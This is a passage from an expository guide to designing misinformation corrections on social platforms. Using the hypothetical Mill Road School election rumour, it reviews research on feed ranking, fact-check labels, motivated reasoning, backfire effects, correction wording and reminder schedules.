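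The likely reason is that the algorithm led people to follow conservative activists, and people keep following accounts after they change their settings. This would also help explain why Meta's experiments found no effect, since they reduced or removed something users had already been exposed to for years. But people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from those who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues found the same pattern after adjusting for age, education and similar traits, though they can't rule out differences in personality.

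Beckwith's *Platform-independent experiment shows tweaking X's feed can alter political attitudes* describes how Piccardi and colleagues changed the feed on X without the company's help. Their browser extension uses a language model to spot posts expressing hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, then moves them up or down the feed. In a ten-day experiment with 1,256 people during the 2024 campaign, those who saw less hostility felt about two points warmer towards the other party on a 100-point scale. Those who saw more felt colder by a similar amount, but nobody knows whether either change lasted.

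None of these experiments tested corrections, but they do show that a change in ranking can greatly alter what people see, so a platform could use ranking to deliver a correction. They give no reason to think that a more varied feed alone will correct a specific false claim. Ruth could see plenty of posts from the council's supporters without learning that the school is open. The results from X also suggest that getting people to follow a reliable local source might have a lasting benefit, but this is a guess, since neither feed changed how many news outlets people followed.

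### Choosing a route to the reader

Designers can compare every delivery method by the share of people exposed to the claim who saw the correction. The counts needed to calculate this share vary by method.

Attaching the correction to the post is usually the best start. The correction then goes wherever the post goes, including into an echo chamber, and readers don't have to follow a fact-checker or click on anything. A separate article has to reach readers, who then have to open it, and only three of those 111 Americans did. But a label misses people who saw the post before the label was added, and platforms attach community notes to only a small share of false posts.

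The usual mistake in measuring a label's reach is to count only people who saw the labelled post. Suppose 6,000 people saw the Mill Road post before it was labelled, 3,000 saw it afterwards, and 1,000 saw only a screenshot. At most 30% of these 10,000 people saw the correction, but a dashboard that covers only the post after labelling would show 100%.

A fact-checker who can't attach anything to a post may do better with ordinary journalism than with another fact-check. In 2020, ten times as many Trump voters opened an article questioning claims of election fraud as opened a fact-check of those claims. The election office could ask the local paper and radio station to mention in their normal coverage of the vote that Mill Road School is open. A survey could then measure how many of the voters who heard the rumour also heard that the school was open.

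If a platform notifies people who have already seen a claim, the correction can reach them without their contacts sharing it or the ranking favoring it. X's planned alerts would go only to users who had reacted to a post. Reaching these users matters because they helped to spread it, but most viewers never react. Suppose 10,000 people see a post and 300 react. If half of those 300 read the alert, it reaches 1.5% of the people exposed. Alerting all 10,000 would reach 25%, even if only a quarter read the alert.

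If a platform alerts every viewer, some will dislike the reminder that it records what they look at, and people will learn to ignore alerts if they come often. A sensible rule would be to alert everyone when the claim could do serious harm and there is still time to prevent it, and otherwise to alert only those who reacted to it. The alert should state the fact, such as "Mill Road School is open for voting", so people get the correction even if they don't open the alert.

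To test alerts, a platform can withhold them from a random sample of the people exposed to a false claim and compare how many in each group saw the correction from any source. It shouldn't withhold alerts about a claim that could cause someone to lose their chance to vote, but it could compare two versions of the alert instead.

Changing the feed's ranking helps when people's contacts have posted the correction but the feed hides it. The simplest rule is to move a correction up for users whose feeds have shown them the claim. This avoids guessing anyone's politics and doesn't use feed space on people who never saw the claim. The platform can apply the rule to a random half of the exposed users and compare the share in each half who had the correction on their screens. It should also record how many stopped to read it, because a higher position doesn't address selective exposure or lack of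 interest.

Ranking can also reduce exposure to false claims. In the experiment by Nyhan and colleagues, posts from sources that repeatedly shared misinformation fell from 0.76% to 0.55% of what people saw, although the change targeted like-minded sources in general. Developers outside the platform could test a ranking rule with a browser extension like the one Piccardi and colleagues built, but the extension would not change what people see in the phone app.

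None of these methods works well in a private chat, where there may be no ranking to change and outsiders can't attach labels. Someone in the group has to be willing to post the correction. That person may also be more credible than the election office, though groups can punish members who dissent. One study cited by Rizoiu and colleagues found that people who engaged with opponents got fewer upvotes in their home communities.

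Well-connected members are the obvious people to ask to post corrections. Hartmann and colleagues describe a study in which a tenth of the hub communities produced 36% of the retweets of false information, and a correction posted by a hub could spread just as far. The strongest partisans are a riskier choice, given how selectively they shared fact-checks in 2012. *Reinforcing Attitudes in a Gatewatching News Era*, which linked survey answers from 783 people to their Facebook and Twitter posts, found that a need for orientation predicted sharing fact-checks better than strong ideology alone did. Need for orientation roughly means wanting information on a subject that matters to you and that you feel unsure about. In Ruth's group, the best messenger might be the neighbour who is always asking whether something is true.

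A trial of messengers should randomise whole groups, because members pass messages on to each other. Before the vote, the election office could recruit one messenger in each of 20 randomly chosen neighbourhood groups out of 40, and send them corrections as they come out. Afterwards it could ask members of all 40 groups which rumours and corrections they had seen. The number of messengers who posted a correction would be a poor measure of how many members saw it, since a message in a busy chat can scroll out of sight within minutes.

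## Correcting people who want the claim to be true

Suppose Ruth does read the election office's correction, which says Mill Road School is open. She still thinks the rumour is probably true because it fits what she already believes about the council.

People on every side of politics hold beliefs that suit them. *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions* (Nyhan, 2021) cites a 2018 poll in which 66% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans believed that Russia had tampered with American vote tallies, a claim that no evidence supports. In the same poll, 82% of Democrats and 29% of Republicans accepted the intelligence agencies' conclusion that Russia had spread fake news to help Donald Trump.

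### How people resist a correction they have read

Ruth may read the correction more critically than she read the rumour. *When Corrections Fail* (Nyhan and Reifler, 2010) draws on research showing that people look for arguments against unwelcome evidence and are less critical of evidence they like. Ruth notices that the list of polling stations is dated last Tuesday, which could be before the pipe burst, but she never asked when the post about the pipe was written.

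She may also discount the election office's denial because she sees the office as part of the council. Even if the evidence is too strong to dispute, people can give it less weight in their overall judgement, according to *Processing of misinformation as motivational and cognitive biases*, a 2024 review.

Or Ruth may accept the fact but keep her attitude. Nyhan describes experiments in which people updated their beliefs and then explained the new facts in a way that suited their politics, for instance by changing whom they blamed. Ruth could accept that the school is open but decide that the council fixed the pipe only because people complained.

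This resistance has limits. Nyhan and Reifler cite work suggesting that people who see enough clear evidence eventually accept a conclusion they dislike.

### Unequal reactions can be rational

Two people who reason perfectly can react very differently to the same correction if they disagree about how reliable the fact-checker is, so a weak reaction does not always come from motivated reasoning.

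Suppose Ruth and her neighbour Daniel both think the rumour is 80% likely to be true, or odds of 4 to 1. A checker then says it is false. Under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief, they should multiply their odds by a likelihood ratio. This ratio is the chance that the checker would call a true claim false, divided by the chance that it would call a false claim false.

Daniel thinks the checker is right nine times out of ten, so his ratio is 0.1 / 0.9, or 1/9. Ruth thinks it is right two times out of three, so hers is 1/2.

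Daniel: 4 × 1/9 = 4/9, or 31%

Ruth: 4 × 1/2 = 2, or 67%

Daniel now thinks the rumour is probably false, while Ruth still thinks it is probably true. The calculation doesn't depend on what Ruth wants to believe, although someone who saw only their answers might call her biased.

People can also come to distrust a fact-checker when they have no motive to. Suppose people give a new checker a 50% chance of being reliable, meaning right 90% of the time, and otherwise assume that its verdicts are coin tosses. If the checker then calls a claim false, people who thought the claim was 80% likely to be true should now give the checker a 34% chance of being reliable, while those who thought the claim was 20% likely to be true should give the checker a 60% chance. The two groups will then react differently to the checker's next correction, even on a subject where they start out agreeing.

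People may not reason like this. Little's *The Distortion of Related Beliefs* presents a formal model in which wanting a conclusion to be true also distorts related beliefs, such as how good or biased a newspaper is. Ruth's low opinion of the election office could therefore be a result of her resistance as well as a cause.

A designer needs to know why Ruth rejects the correction, because the remedies differ. A different source should help if she only distrusts the checker, but if she wants the rumour to be true, she may find fault with the new source too.

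### Experiments that separate motive from trust

We can't tell these explanations apart by comparing how far two political camps shift their views, because the camps also differ in what they already believe and whom they trust. One way to avoid this problem is to send people messages that contain no evidence.

Thaler (2020), in *The Fake News Effect*, tested about 1,000 Americans on nine political topics, including crime and gun laws. Participants answered a numerical question with a figure they thought was equally likely to be too high or too low. They then received a message that the true figure was higher or lower than their answer. The message came from a source that either always told the truth or always lied, and participants had to judge which.

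Since participants considered both directions equally likely, the message gave them no evidence about its source. Yet they rated messages that suited their party as 9 percentage points more likely to be true than messages that didn't. The gap was wider among stronger partisans, and ratings on neutral topics fell in between. The result held up when Thaler repeated the experiment a year later.

This is good evidence that motivated reasoning exists, but the effect is modest. Thaler's model treats a motive as extra evidence. If the 9-point gap is centred on 50%, that evidence has a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. Such a motive would leave Daniel at 35% instead of 31%, whereas Ruth's lower trust in the checker left her at 67%. The comparison is rough, because people may care more about a rumour in their own neighbourhood than about a survey question.

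Merola argues in *What Shapes Political Information Processing?* that a proper test has to change what people want to believe. Little and Nunnari (2025) tried to do this in *Does Partisanship or Arguing Activate Political Motivated Reasoning?*, and also varied the order of the information. Order shouldn't affect the final belief of someone who follows Bayes' rule. But if a motive distorts how people take in evidence, the motive should have more effect when they acquire it before they see the evidence.

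In their first experiment, Americans read about real ballot propositions, with arguments on both sides and examples of politicians who supported or opposed each proposition. Endorsements from a participant's own party had a large influence, but no more when they came before the arguments than after.

In the second experiment, participants were randomly assigned to argue for or against a proposition. Some learned their side only after reading the information. Among them, those who argued in favour were about 7% more likely to say they would vote for the proposition than those who argued against. Among people who knew their side from the start, the difference was nearly 12%.

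Having a case to argue therefore distorted how people read the evidence, but party endorsements didn't. This seems to conflict with Thaler's result, but the propositions had supporters in both parties, so party loyalty may have mattered less than it does for crime or guns. The effect of arguing a case is a reason for correction tools to reach people before they start defending a claim. Ruth will probably read the election office's message more fairly if she sees it before she has argued about the rumour with anyone.

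Intelligence doesn't seem to make the problem worse, although some researchers have suspected that clever people are better at explaining away unwelcome facts. *Bayesian or biased?* compares people's updated political beliefs with a Bayesian benchmark, and reports that those who scored higher on a test of analytic thinking ended up closer to that benchmark.

### The rise and fall of the worldview backfire effect

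People who argue hard enough against a correction might come to believe the false claim more strongly than before. Nyhan and Reifler found apparent evidence of this among students at a Catholic university in the American Midwest.

In autumn 2005, 130 students read a mock news story about a speech in which President Bush defended the Iraq war. One version added that an official report had found no stockpiles of weapons of mass destruction. Among the 33 conservatives, 64% of those who read this correction agreed that Iraq had had such weapons just before the invasion, compared with 32% of those who did not. Among the other students, the correction lowered agreement from 22% to 13%.

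A follow-up study the next spring tested more claims on 197 students. A correction of the claim that Bush's tax cuts had increased government revenue also seemed to backfire. Among conservatives, 36% of those who didn't see the correction agreed with the claim, compared with 67% of those who did. Another correction dealt with a claim that suited liberals, that Bush had banned stem cell research. It worked on conservatives and centrists but had no clear effect on liberals.

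However, in a new version of the Iraq experiment, the correction made conservatives' beliefs more accurate, reversing the first result. Whether the story appeared to come from Fox News or the New York Times made no difference in any of these experiments, so distrust of the news outlet is unlikely to explain the backfire.

The evidence for backfire was mixed from the start, and in a group of 33 conservatives, a few different answers would have changed the result a lot. Many people still took the paper as proof that corrections generally make things worse.

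Wood and Porter (2016), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people. They chose polarised issues where backfire seemed most likely, but found no backfire. Poynter (2016) reported that an earlier draft, covering 36 issues, had found one case, again on Iraq's weapons. According to Mind Hacks' *The backfire effect is elusive* (2018), corrections significantly improved beliefs on 85% of the issues among liberals, 96% among moderates and 83% among conservatives.

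Some apparent backfire probably comes from poor measurement. In *Backfire effects after correcting misinformation are strongly associated with reliability*, Swire-Thompson, Miklaucic and colleagues (2021) linked it to survey questions that the same people answer differently on different occasions. If answers vary at random, some people will move towards the false claim after a correction, but they might have done so without the correction.

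By 2021, Nyhan had concluded that backfire was extremely rare and that it couldn't explain why false beliefs last. He blamed other problems, including corrections that don't reach the right people, effects that fade, and politicians who keep repeating the claim. For example, more Americans accepted that Barack Obama was born in the United States after he released his full birth certificate in April 2011, but by 2012 the share who did had fallen back to its earlier level. Fear of a worldview backfire is therefore a poor reason to withhold a correction. It is better to plan for the false claim to return and to show the correction again when it does.

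### Labels for people who distrust fact-checkers

If distrust explains much of the resistance, fact-checkers' labels should work least well on people who distrust fact-checkers. Martel and Rand tested this in *Fact-checker warning labels are effective even for those who distrust fact-checkers* (2024), which combined 21 experiments with a total of 14,133 participants.

*Online Fact-Checker Labels Work* (2024), from the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, summarizes research that began by surveying 1,000 people to check a measure of trust in fact-checkers. The measure includes questions such as how often fact-checkers can be trusted to check the news fairly. The summary reports that people further to the right trusted fact-checkers less, and that the gap between the parties was wider among people who knew more about news and thought more analytically.

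In the experiments, participants judged true and false headlines. A randomly chosen group saw warning labels on most of the false ones, and the control group saw no labels. Ten of the experiments measured belief and eleven measured willingness to share.

| Participants | Belief in false headlines, compared with no labels | Sharing of false headlines, compared with no labels |
|---|---|---|
| All | 27.6% lower | 24.7% lower |
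| Those who most distrusted fact-checkers | 12.9% lower | 16.7% lower |

These are relative reductions. If false headlines got an average accuracy rating of 40 out of 100 without labels, the labels would lower it to about 29 overall, and to about 35 among the most distrustful.

Among the most distrustful, the labels had about half their usual effect on belief and two-thirds of their usual effect on sharing. The Bayesian account can explain this, since a person with little trust in a checker can still treat its verdict as some evidence. People may also think fact-checkers are good at checking claims but unfair in choosing them, in which case they can accept each verdict while objecting to the selection.

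Concern for their reputation may also stop people from sharing a labelled story. Martel's earlier thesis on the same research, *Are Fact-checks Effective Even for Those Who Distrust Fact-checkers?*, found that distrust of fact-checkers weakened the labels' effect on belief, but found no evidence that it weakened their effect on sharing. We would expect this if reputation matters more for sharing than for belief.

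These experiments show that labels can work despite distrust, but their effects may be smaller on a real platform. Participants had to answer a question about each headline, so they were more likely to notice a label than someone scrolling through a feed. They also only said what they would share. On a platform, a distrustful user can ignore the label or share the post with a comment attacking the fact-checkers. The people who distrust fact-checkers most may also be less willing to take part in academic research.

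### Choosing who delivers the correction

Experiments have found surprisingly little benefit in countering distrust by using a fact-checker from the reader's own side. In *Partisan Fact-Checkers' Warnings Can Effectively Correct Individuals' Misbeliefs About Political Misinformation*, Lee, Seo and colleagues (2025) invented two fact-checkers and told 216 participants that one leaned liberal and the other conservative. The participants then rated the accuracy of 12 political headlines from 1 to 7.

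False headlines that suited a participant's politics averaged 4.24 without a warning. A warning from the checker on the participant's own side lowered this to 2.64, and one from the opposing checker to 2.81. The difference between the two checkers was not statistically significant.

In one case, the opposing checker seemed to have an advantage. Conservatives rated false pro-liberal headlines at 2.45 without a warning, but at 1.73 when the liberal checker flagged them. A source that corrects its own side may seem more honest. But these conservatives already doubted the headlines, so they needed the correction less.

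The experiment was small. Both checkers also flagged every false headline and no true ones, so people may react differently to a partisan checker whose mistakes favor its own side.

In *Processing political misinformation*, Swire and colleagues corrected claims by Donald Trump and attributed the corrections to Republicans, Democrats or a non-partisan site. The source mattered less than whether participants supported Trump, and they found no worldview backfire in either experiment. They cite earlier work by Berinsky, in which corrections of health care rumours worked better when they came from Republicans, an unlikely source. Perhaps an unexpected source helps mainly when it contradicts its own party's usual position.

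In *Does the Source of a Warning Matter?*, Horne (2024) compared warnings from the platform, other users, fact-checkers and an AI tool. Each of the 2,049 participants, all Facebook or Twitter users, saw eight posts. All four kinds of warning reduced trust in false posts, with effect sizes from 0.27 for the platform to 0.43 for the AI tool. Warnings from other users had no clear effect on willingness to share, while the other three reduced it slightly.

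The differences between sources were mostly too small to be reliable, but they were larger among people who distrusted news organisations. In that group, the AI warning had an effect of 0.47 on trust in false posts, compared with 0.21 for fact-checkers and 0.20 for other users. The platform's own warning had no clear effect.

These people may see software as less partisan than journalists. But an earlier study that Horne cites found the opposite ranking for sharing, with fact-checkers the most effective and AI the least. Horne also collected the data in May 2023, and opinions of AI may have changed since. A designer would need to retest this with current users, and should credit a verdict to software only if software made it.

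Explaining a fact-check may increase trust in it more than changing who it comes from. *Community notes increase trust in fact-checking on social media* reports people's trust in different fact-checks on a scale from 0 to 1. A simple flag scored 0.57 when it came from users and 0.59 when it came from experts, but a user's note that explained the problem scored 0.63. Trust in the notes still differed by political side, at 0.68 among Biden supporters and 0.58 among Trump supporters.

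Some qualities of a correction's source matter more than others. In the experiment reported in *Corrections of Scientific Misinformation are Impacted by Source Traits*, a source's expertise and integrity made people believe the correction more and the false claim less. Calling the correction a "fact-check" also worked better than presenting it as a scientific disagreement. People changed their beliefs less when the false claim was political, but corrections still helped.

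Designers shouldn't choose a source just by asking people which labels they think work. In a survey described in infoDOCKET's *Journalistic Interventions Matter*, Republicans rated every type of label as less effective than Democrats did. But Martel and Rand found that people can respond to a label even when they say they distrust the people behind it.

The election office has the expertise to correct the Mill Road rumour, but Ruth's neighbours doubt its integrity. A better messenger might be a local candidate who has spent the campaign attacking the council. The candidate has no reason to protect the council and wants these residents to vote. The message could include the official list and a photograph of the polling notice on the school gate, so residents don't have to take the candidate's word for it.

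### When the fact changes but the attitude doesn't

Even people who accept a correction may keep the opinion that made the claim attractive. *Would I lie to you?* (Prike, Reason and colleagues, 2023) describes two American studies in which people accepted corrections of Trump's statements but didn't change their feelings towards him or their voting intentions. A later American study included supporters of both Trump and Bernie Sanders. When most of the statements they saw were false, their support for their favoured politician fell very slightly. A similar Australian study found an effect six times as large.

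Prike and colleagues then ran two experiments in Britain with 470 people. Participants rated true and false statements by members of Parliament, read a fact-check of each one, and rated the statements again. They believed the false statements much less afterwards, even when the politician belonged to the party they supported. They also became less willing to vote for politicians from that party (d = 0.41 in the first experiment).

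Every participant saw the fact-checks, so there was no control group to show how much of that drop they caused. Reading the statements or answering the same questions twice may also have contributed. The drop was similar whether half or four-fifths of the statements were false. Prike and colleagues suggest that people may expect politicians to be accurate more than half the time, so even the balanced set disappointed them. Voters may also change their minds about a lesser-known MP more easily than about a president.

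Someone who supports a politician's tax policy can learn that the politician was wrong about crime and still have good reason to vote for them. An attitude should change only if it depended on the false claim, so an unchanged vote doesn't necessarily mean that the correction failed or that the voter is irrational.

People don't always change their attitudes when they learn a fact that seems relevant. Nyhan and Reifler describe an experiment in which students changed their opinions about welfare after learning how much the government spent on it. But in another study, correcting people's estimates of the number of immigrants had little effect on their attitudes to immigration.

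A designer should therefore decide in advance what a correction is meant to change. The correction to the Mill Road rumour is meant to change where people go to vote, so it has worked if Ruth goes to the school, even if she still despises the council.

### Finding resistance in the results

A correction can lower average belief in a claim without changing the minds of the people who want it to be true. Suppose a trial has equal numbers of the council's supporters and critics, and a correction lowers belief in the Mill Road rumour by 15 points on average. Belief may have fallen by 15 points in both groups, or by 30 points among supporters and not at all among critics, who are the most likely to believe the rumour. A trial should report the results for each group separately.

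Sometimes a correction has no effect on a group because its members never believed the claim. Lee and colleagues found that without a warning, participants rated false headlines that went against their politics at 2.38 out of 7, which left little room for a warning to lower the rating. The first thing to check is therefore how much each group believes the claim without a correction.

If a group believes the claim and a correction doesn't change that, the designer can show half of its members the same correction from a different source. If the new source works, the group probably distrusted the original one. If it doesn't, people may distrust both sources, want the claim to be true, or believe it for other reasons that the correction didn't address.

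A trial needs to ask about both belief and action to find people who accept the fact but don't act on it. The election office could ask people whether Mill Road School is open and where they plan to vote. If the first answer improves and the second doesn't, the correction needs clearer practical advice, or something other than the rumour is affecting the decision.

Surveys can also make people seem more resistant to correction than they are, because some people give the answer that supports their side even if they don't believe it. Nyhan reports that paying people for correct answers usually narrows the gap between the parties' answers. But the effect is modest for the best-known disputes, which suggests that most people believe the answers they give.

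Comparing effects between groups also requires a much larger trial than measuring an average effect. If the difference in effect between two equally large political camps is half the size of the average effect, detecting it takes 16 times as many people, or about 3,000 in each arm instead of 190. In a smaller trial, one camp can easily seem not to respond, or to move in the wrong direction, by chance.

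## Wording and repeating a correction so that it is remembered

Ruth may read the election office's correction, believe it, and still think of a burst pipe on the morning of the vote. This would be an example of the continued influence effect, which a designer can try to weaken through reminders and the wording of the correction.

### The warehouse fire

Johnson and Seifert published the classic experiment in 1994. American students read short messages about a warehouse fire that may have started with a short circuit in a closet. One group read that somebody had carelessly stored flammable materials there, and later read a correction saying that the closet had been empty. A control group learned from the start that it was empty. Both groups remembered the story about equally well, but the students who had read the false message brought it up far more often when they explained the fire (d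 = 1.52).

Laurent, Kosinski and Rusinek (2023), in *I know It's false, but I keep thinking as if it were*, repeated the experiment online with 44 French speakers. For each of six questions, such as where the explosions probably happened, participants divided ten points among four answers. One answer to each question fitted the false cause, so spreading the points evenly would give those answers 15 of the 60 points. The control group gave them 15.8, and the group that had read the false message and its correction gave them 21.7. This difference (d = 0.69) is less than half the original effect, and with so few participants the true figure could be anywhere from 0.08 to 1.29.

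Part of the effect may come from merely mentioning a plausible cause. Laurent and colleagues describe two earlier experiments in which the control group's correction also mentioned paint and gas cylinders, and the control group blamed these materials as often as the other group did.

Forgetting the correction doesn't fully explain the effect either. Connor Desai and Reimers (2022), in *Does explaining the origins of misinformation improve the effectiveness of a given correction?*, showed 365 Americans the warehouse story as a series of tweets. Among those who read a plain correction, 27% recalled it and still blamed the paint or gas at least once. But people who read that correction blamed the false cause only about a third as often as people who read none.

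### Two explanations

Under the selective retrieval account, the false claim and the correction are both in memory, but the claim comes to mind more easily. The words "Mill Road" are enough to remind Ruth of the pipe, while recalling the correction takes effort. If this is right, a correction should be easy to connect with the claim, and people will need reminders of the correction.

Under the model-updating account, people build a picture of what happened, and the false claim links the events in it. Once a correction removes the paint and gas from the warehouse story, nothing explains the explosions, so readers return to the cause they know. A correction should therefore supply another cause. For the fire, Laurent and colleagues suggest adding that it was a criminal act, not negligence.

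The accounts are compatible, and a good correction can address both. Suppose Ruth's neighbours believed the rumour partly because they had seen a water company van outside the school. "There is no burst pipe" would leave the van unexplained, so a better correction is "The van was there to replace a meter, and Mill Road School is open for voting." An office that doesn't know why the van was there shouldn't guess.

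### Which wording helps

The best-supported advice is to give the true fact along with the denial. Wahlheim, Kemp and colleagues (2025), in *Sustaining corrected beliefs in false news headlines over time*, compared three kinds of correction for headlines such as "The price of gasoline rose 25% in the first half of 2018". One repeated the false figure with a label, another gave only the true figure (15%), and the third showed both in turn. They tested 351 people again after a week and another 369 after a month.

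On the day people saw the corrections, repeating the false detail with a label worked as well as showing both the false and true details, and giving only the true detail worked worst. A week later and a month later, people who had seen both details believed the false headlines least. The advantage over the next best format was small (d = 0.21), and may be partly because those people spent 16 seconds on each correction instead of 8.

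A same-day test could easily fail to show this advantage. In *Is Explanation the Cure?* (2023), 215 people judged news claims in two rounds. One group got warning tags, another got explanations of why claims were false, and a control group got neither. Accuracy on the false claims rose from 40% to 72% with the tags and from 41% to 77% with the explanations, so the tags alone produced most of the immediate gain that the explanations did. Accuracy hardly changed in the control group.

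Explaining how a falsehood arose seems to add little to a correction. Connor Desai and Reimers told some participants that the false report about the closet was an honest mistake and others that it was a lie. Neither explanation worked detectably better than a plain correction. In the first experiment, the honest-mistake explanation could have had any effect from 44% fewer references to the false cause to 32% more, so a moderate benefit is still possible.

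Their second experiment, with 158 people, added a story about a van crash wrongly blamed on a drunk driver. After a plain correction, 65% of people who read the fire story recalled the correction but still used the false cause, compared with 22% of those who read the crash story. These percentages are rough, because each group had only about 20 people and the same fire story had produced 27% in the first experiment. Still, the choice of story seems to matter more than the account of who made the mistake, so a designer should test several real claims before trusting a template.

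### Order, sandwiches and stories

Writers of corrections have long argued about whether to put the myth or the fact first. Starting with the myth shows readers what is being corrected and leaves the fact freshest in their minds, whereas starting with the fact lets it frame the rest. *Correction format has a limited role when debunking misinformation* (Swire-Thompson, Cook and colleagues, 2021) reports four experiments on the question.

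| Participants | Test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 588 Americans, climate myths | Same session | No difference on two of three measures; on the third, fact-first did better |
| 1,002 students on an online climate course | At the end of the course | No difference |
| 99 online workers, myths on five topics | Same session | No difference |
| 197 university students, the same myths | After one or three weeks | Myth-first slightly better |

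The exception in the first experiment was a question about how many climate scientists agree that humans are causing global warming. The correction gave the figure as 97%. People who read the fact first estimated 89% on average, and those who read the myth first estimated 77%. A single question is weak evidence, but it may be worth opening a correction with the fact when the fact is a short, surprising number.

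In the last experiment, format accounted for about 2% of the variation in belief, compared with 28% when the analysis also included uncorrected myths. Receiving a correction at all therefore matters far more than how its parts are arranged.

Students who had read only corrected myths about a topic later rated true statements about it as less true than students who had read nothing did. Swire-Thompson and colleagues suspect that testing closely related claims together caused this. Even so, a page of corrected election rumours should include some plain facts, such as which polling stations are open.

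The "truth sandwich" puts the myth between two statements of the fact. König (2023), in *Debunking nutrition myths*, notes that handbooks on communicating about climate change and vaccination recommend it. In *The truth sandwich format does not enhance the correction of misinformation* (2025), Swire-Thompson, Butler and Rapp tested it on cancer myths with 1,046 people, comparing it with a simpler correction that states the myth first and then the facts. Both formats worked very well, and the sandwich had no advantage either immediately or after two weeks. The result was the same among people who favoured alternative medicine, who are especially likely to believe such myths.

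Telling the correction as a story is another common suggestion. Ecker, Butler and Hamby compared narrative with plain corrections in *You don't have to tell a story!* (2020) and concluded that a correction doesn't need to be a story.

A designer can therefore let writers choose the order, layout and storytelling. The template should require the false claim in recognisable form, a clear statement that it is false, and the true fact that replaces it. If people have seen something that made the claim plausible, the correction should explain that too.

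### How quickly corrections fade

Even after a well-worded correction, people tend to drift back towards the old belief, which researchers call "belief regression". In *Memory failure predicts belief regression after the correction of misinformation* (2023), Swire-Thompson, Dobbs and colleagues studied this in 612 people and linked it to forgetting that the claim had been corrected.

Wahlheim and colleagues found the same link. When people were certain after a week or a month that a headline had been corrected, they still doubted it, but once they had lost that certainty, their belief mostly returned to about its starting level. Belief sometimes rose above that level when the correction had shown only the false detail or only the true one and people didn't recognise it. But people may also work backwards from doubting a headline to assuming it was corrected.

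Changing people's memory directly is a better test of whether remembering a fact-check affects belief. *Multiple-Choice Quizzes Improve Memory for Misinformation Debunks, but Do Not Reduce Belief* tested this by quizzing readers on fact-checks. The quizzes improved memory for the fact-checks but didn't make readers' judgements of the false claims more accurate. Remembering what a fact-check said may therefore not be enough if people don't think of it when they judge the claim.

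As the effect of a correction fades, people's politics can influence what they believe. In *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted*, Grady, Ditto and Loftus showed Americans 12 true headlines and three they had invented. A warning that an invented headline was false appeared before it, below it, or after participants had rated it. Two weeks later, 418 participants rated the headlines again without warnings.

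On the first day, people who hadn't yet seen a warning rated the invented headlines that suited their politics 0.63 points higher on a five-point scale than those that didn't. The gap was 0.22 for people who saw the warning below the headline and 0.08 for those who saw it first. After two weeks, the gap was about 0.50 across all the groups. At the end, participants judged an average of 1.36 of the three invented headlines to be true. Every participant had received warnings, so the experiment can't show how much the warnings helped.

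### Reminders

A light reminder can slow the decline in a correction's effect. In *Time is the fire in which message effects burn*, Chae, Groeling and Song report two experiments with a total of 6,983 Americans. In the first, people rated claims about politicians that PolitiFact had checked, then rated them again two weeks later. The fact-checks changed beliefs immediately, but most of the effect was gone by the second rating.

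The second experiment used two misleading claims, one about Donald Trump's plans for Medicare and one about Kamala Harris's position on police funding. After reading the fact-checks, some participants received accuracy reminders, short messages asking them to keep thinking about whether the claims were accurate. According to Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Lessons learned*, the effect of a fact-check weakened after about five to seven days, but lasted up to two weeks with reminders.

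Yonsei Comm SSK's *Longitudinal dynamics of fact-checking and misinformation correction* (2026), a summary from Song's research group, suggests that the truth stops being "top of mind", though people don't necessarily forget it. That would explain why a reminder can work without repeating the fact-check, and it fits the disappointing result for quizzes.

Other corrections have lasted longer without any reminder. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) cites fact-checks in Argentina, Nigeria, South Africa and Britain that still had a detectable effect after two weeks. It also cites corrections about Covid whose effects disappeared within weeks. Swire-Thompson and colleagues tested explanations of about 65 words that corrected myths, and these still worked after three weeks. But they covered subjects like alcohol and sleep, which people have less reason to argue about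 than Trump or Harris. A designer should measure how long corrections last for each kind of claim rather than assume one figure applies to all.

### Measuring what is left

To measure decay, a trial needs an uncorrected group at every delay. The experiments on little-known claims by Ecker and colleagues show why. In the second of them, average belief in the false claims was as follows:

| What people had seen | Tested at once | Tested after a week |
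|---|---|---|
| The false claims only | 3.88 | 5.06 |
| The false claims, then fact-checks | 1.92 | 3.82 |
| Effect of the fact-checks | 1.96 | 1.24 |

About 63% of the fact-checks' effect remained after a week, because belief had risen in the meantime among people who had seen no fact-check. Comparing the corrected group's 3.82 after a week with the uncorrected group's 3.88 on the first day would wrongly suggest that the fact-checks had stopped working.

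Small samples can lead to the same mistake. If half the effect remains at follow-up, detecting it takes four times as many people. A simple trial that needs 190 people per group to detect the effect on the day would need about 760 at follow-up. About a fifth of the participants in *Nevertheless, partisanship persisted* didn't return after two weeks. At that rate, the trial would need to start with about 960 per group.

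### A schedule for one correction

The election office has ten days between the Mill Road rumour and the vote. It should send the full correction on the first day and a reminder on about the fifth, before the correction's effect is likely to have weakened much. The reminder could ask "Have you checked where you vote?" and link to the official list. On the morning of the vote, the office should state the fact instead of asking a question, "Mill Road School is open for voting today", because people have to act on it within hours.

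No platform can remind people of a correction every five days forever, so when a claim has no deadline, the obvious time to repeat the correction is when somebody sees the claim again. In *One Dose Is Not Enough*, people's beliefs about Covid improved after they saw corrective infographics, then got worse again if they saw misinformation next. A platform that recognises a new copy of a corrected claim can show the correction with it, even to users who read the correction a month ago.

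The tool's developers should measure belief in the corrected claim on the day people see the correction, one and two weeks later, and on any date when people have to act. They should randomly assign who receives reminders and ideally question different people each time, because asking someone to rate a claim's accuracy may itself work as a reminder. People should also rate true claims, in case repeated reminders make them doubt those too.

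When a correction fails, the corrected and uncorrected groups typically differ a lot on the first day but little or not at all at follow-up. Asking people whether they remember the correction helps explain why. If most don't, the designer can try an earlier reminder or a correction that pairs the false claim with the true fact. If they remember it but still believe the claim, they may distrust the source or want the claim to be true, and more reminders probably won't help much.

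Continued influence is harder to spot because people give the right answer to a direct question. Ruth might say that Mill Road School is open, then advise a neighbour to allow time for the trip across the river. A follow-up survey should include a question that requires people to use the fact, such as "What would you tell a neighbour who asked where to vote?" If the direct answers are right and the advice is wrong, the correction probably needs to explain better what made the rumour seem plausible.

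## Correcting people in front of their peers

By election day Ruth has read, believed and remembered the correction, and she votes at Mill Road School. But she still won't contradict her popular friend in the neighbourhood group, and more evidence wouldn't change that.

Peer pressure can also act earlier, when people decide whether to share a claim and whether to check it.

### The cost of not joining in

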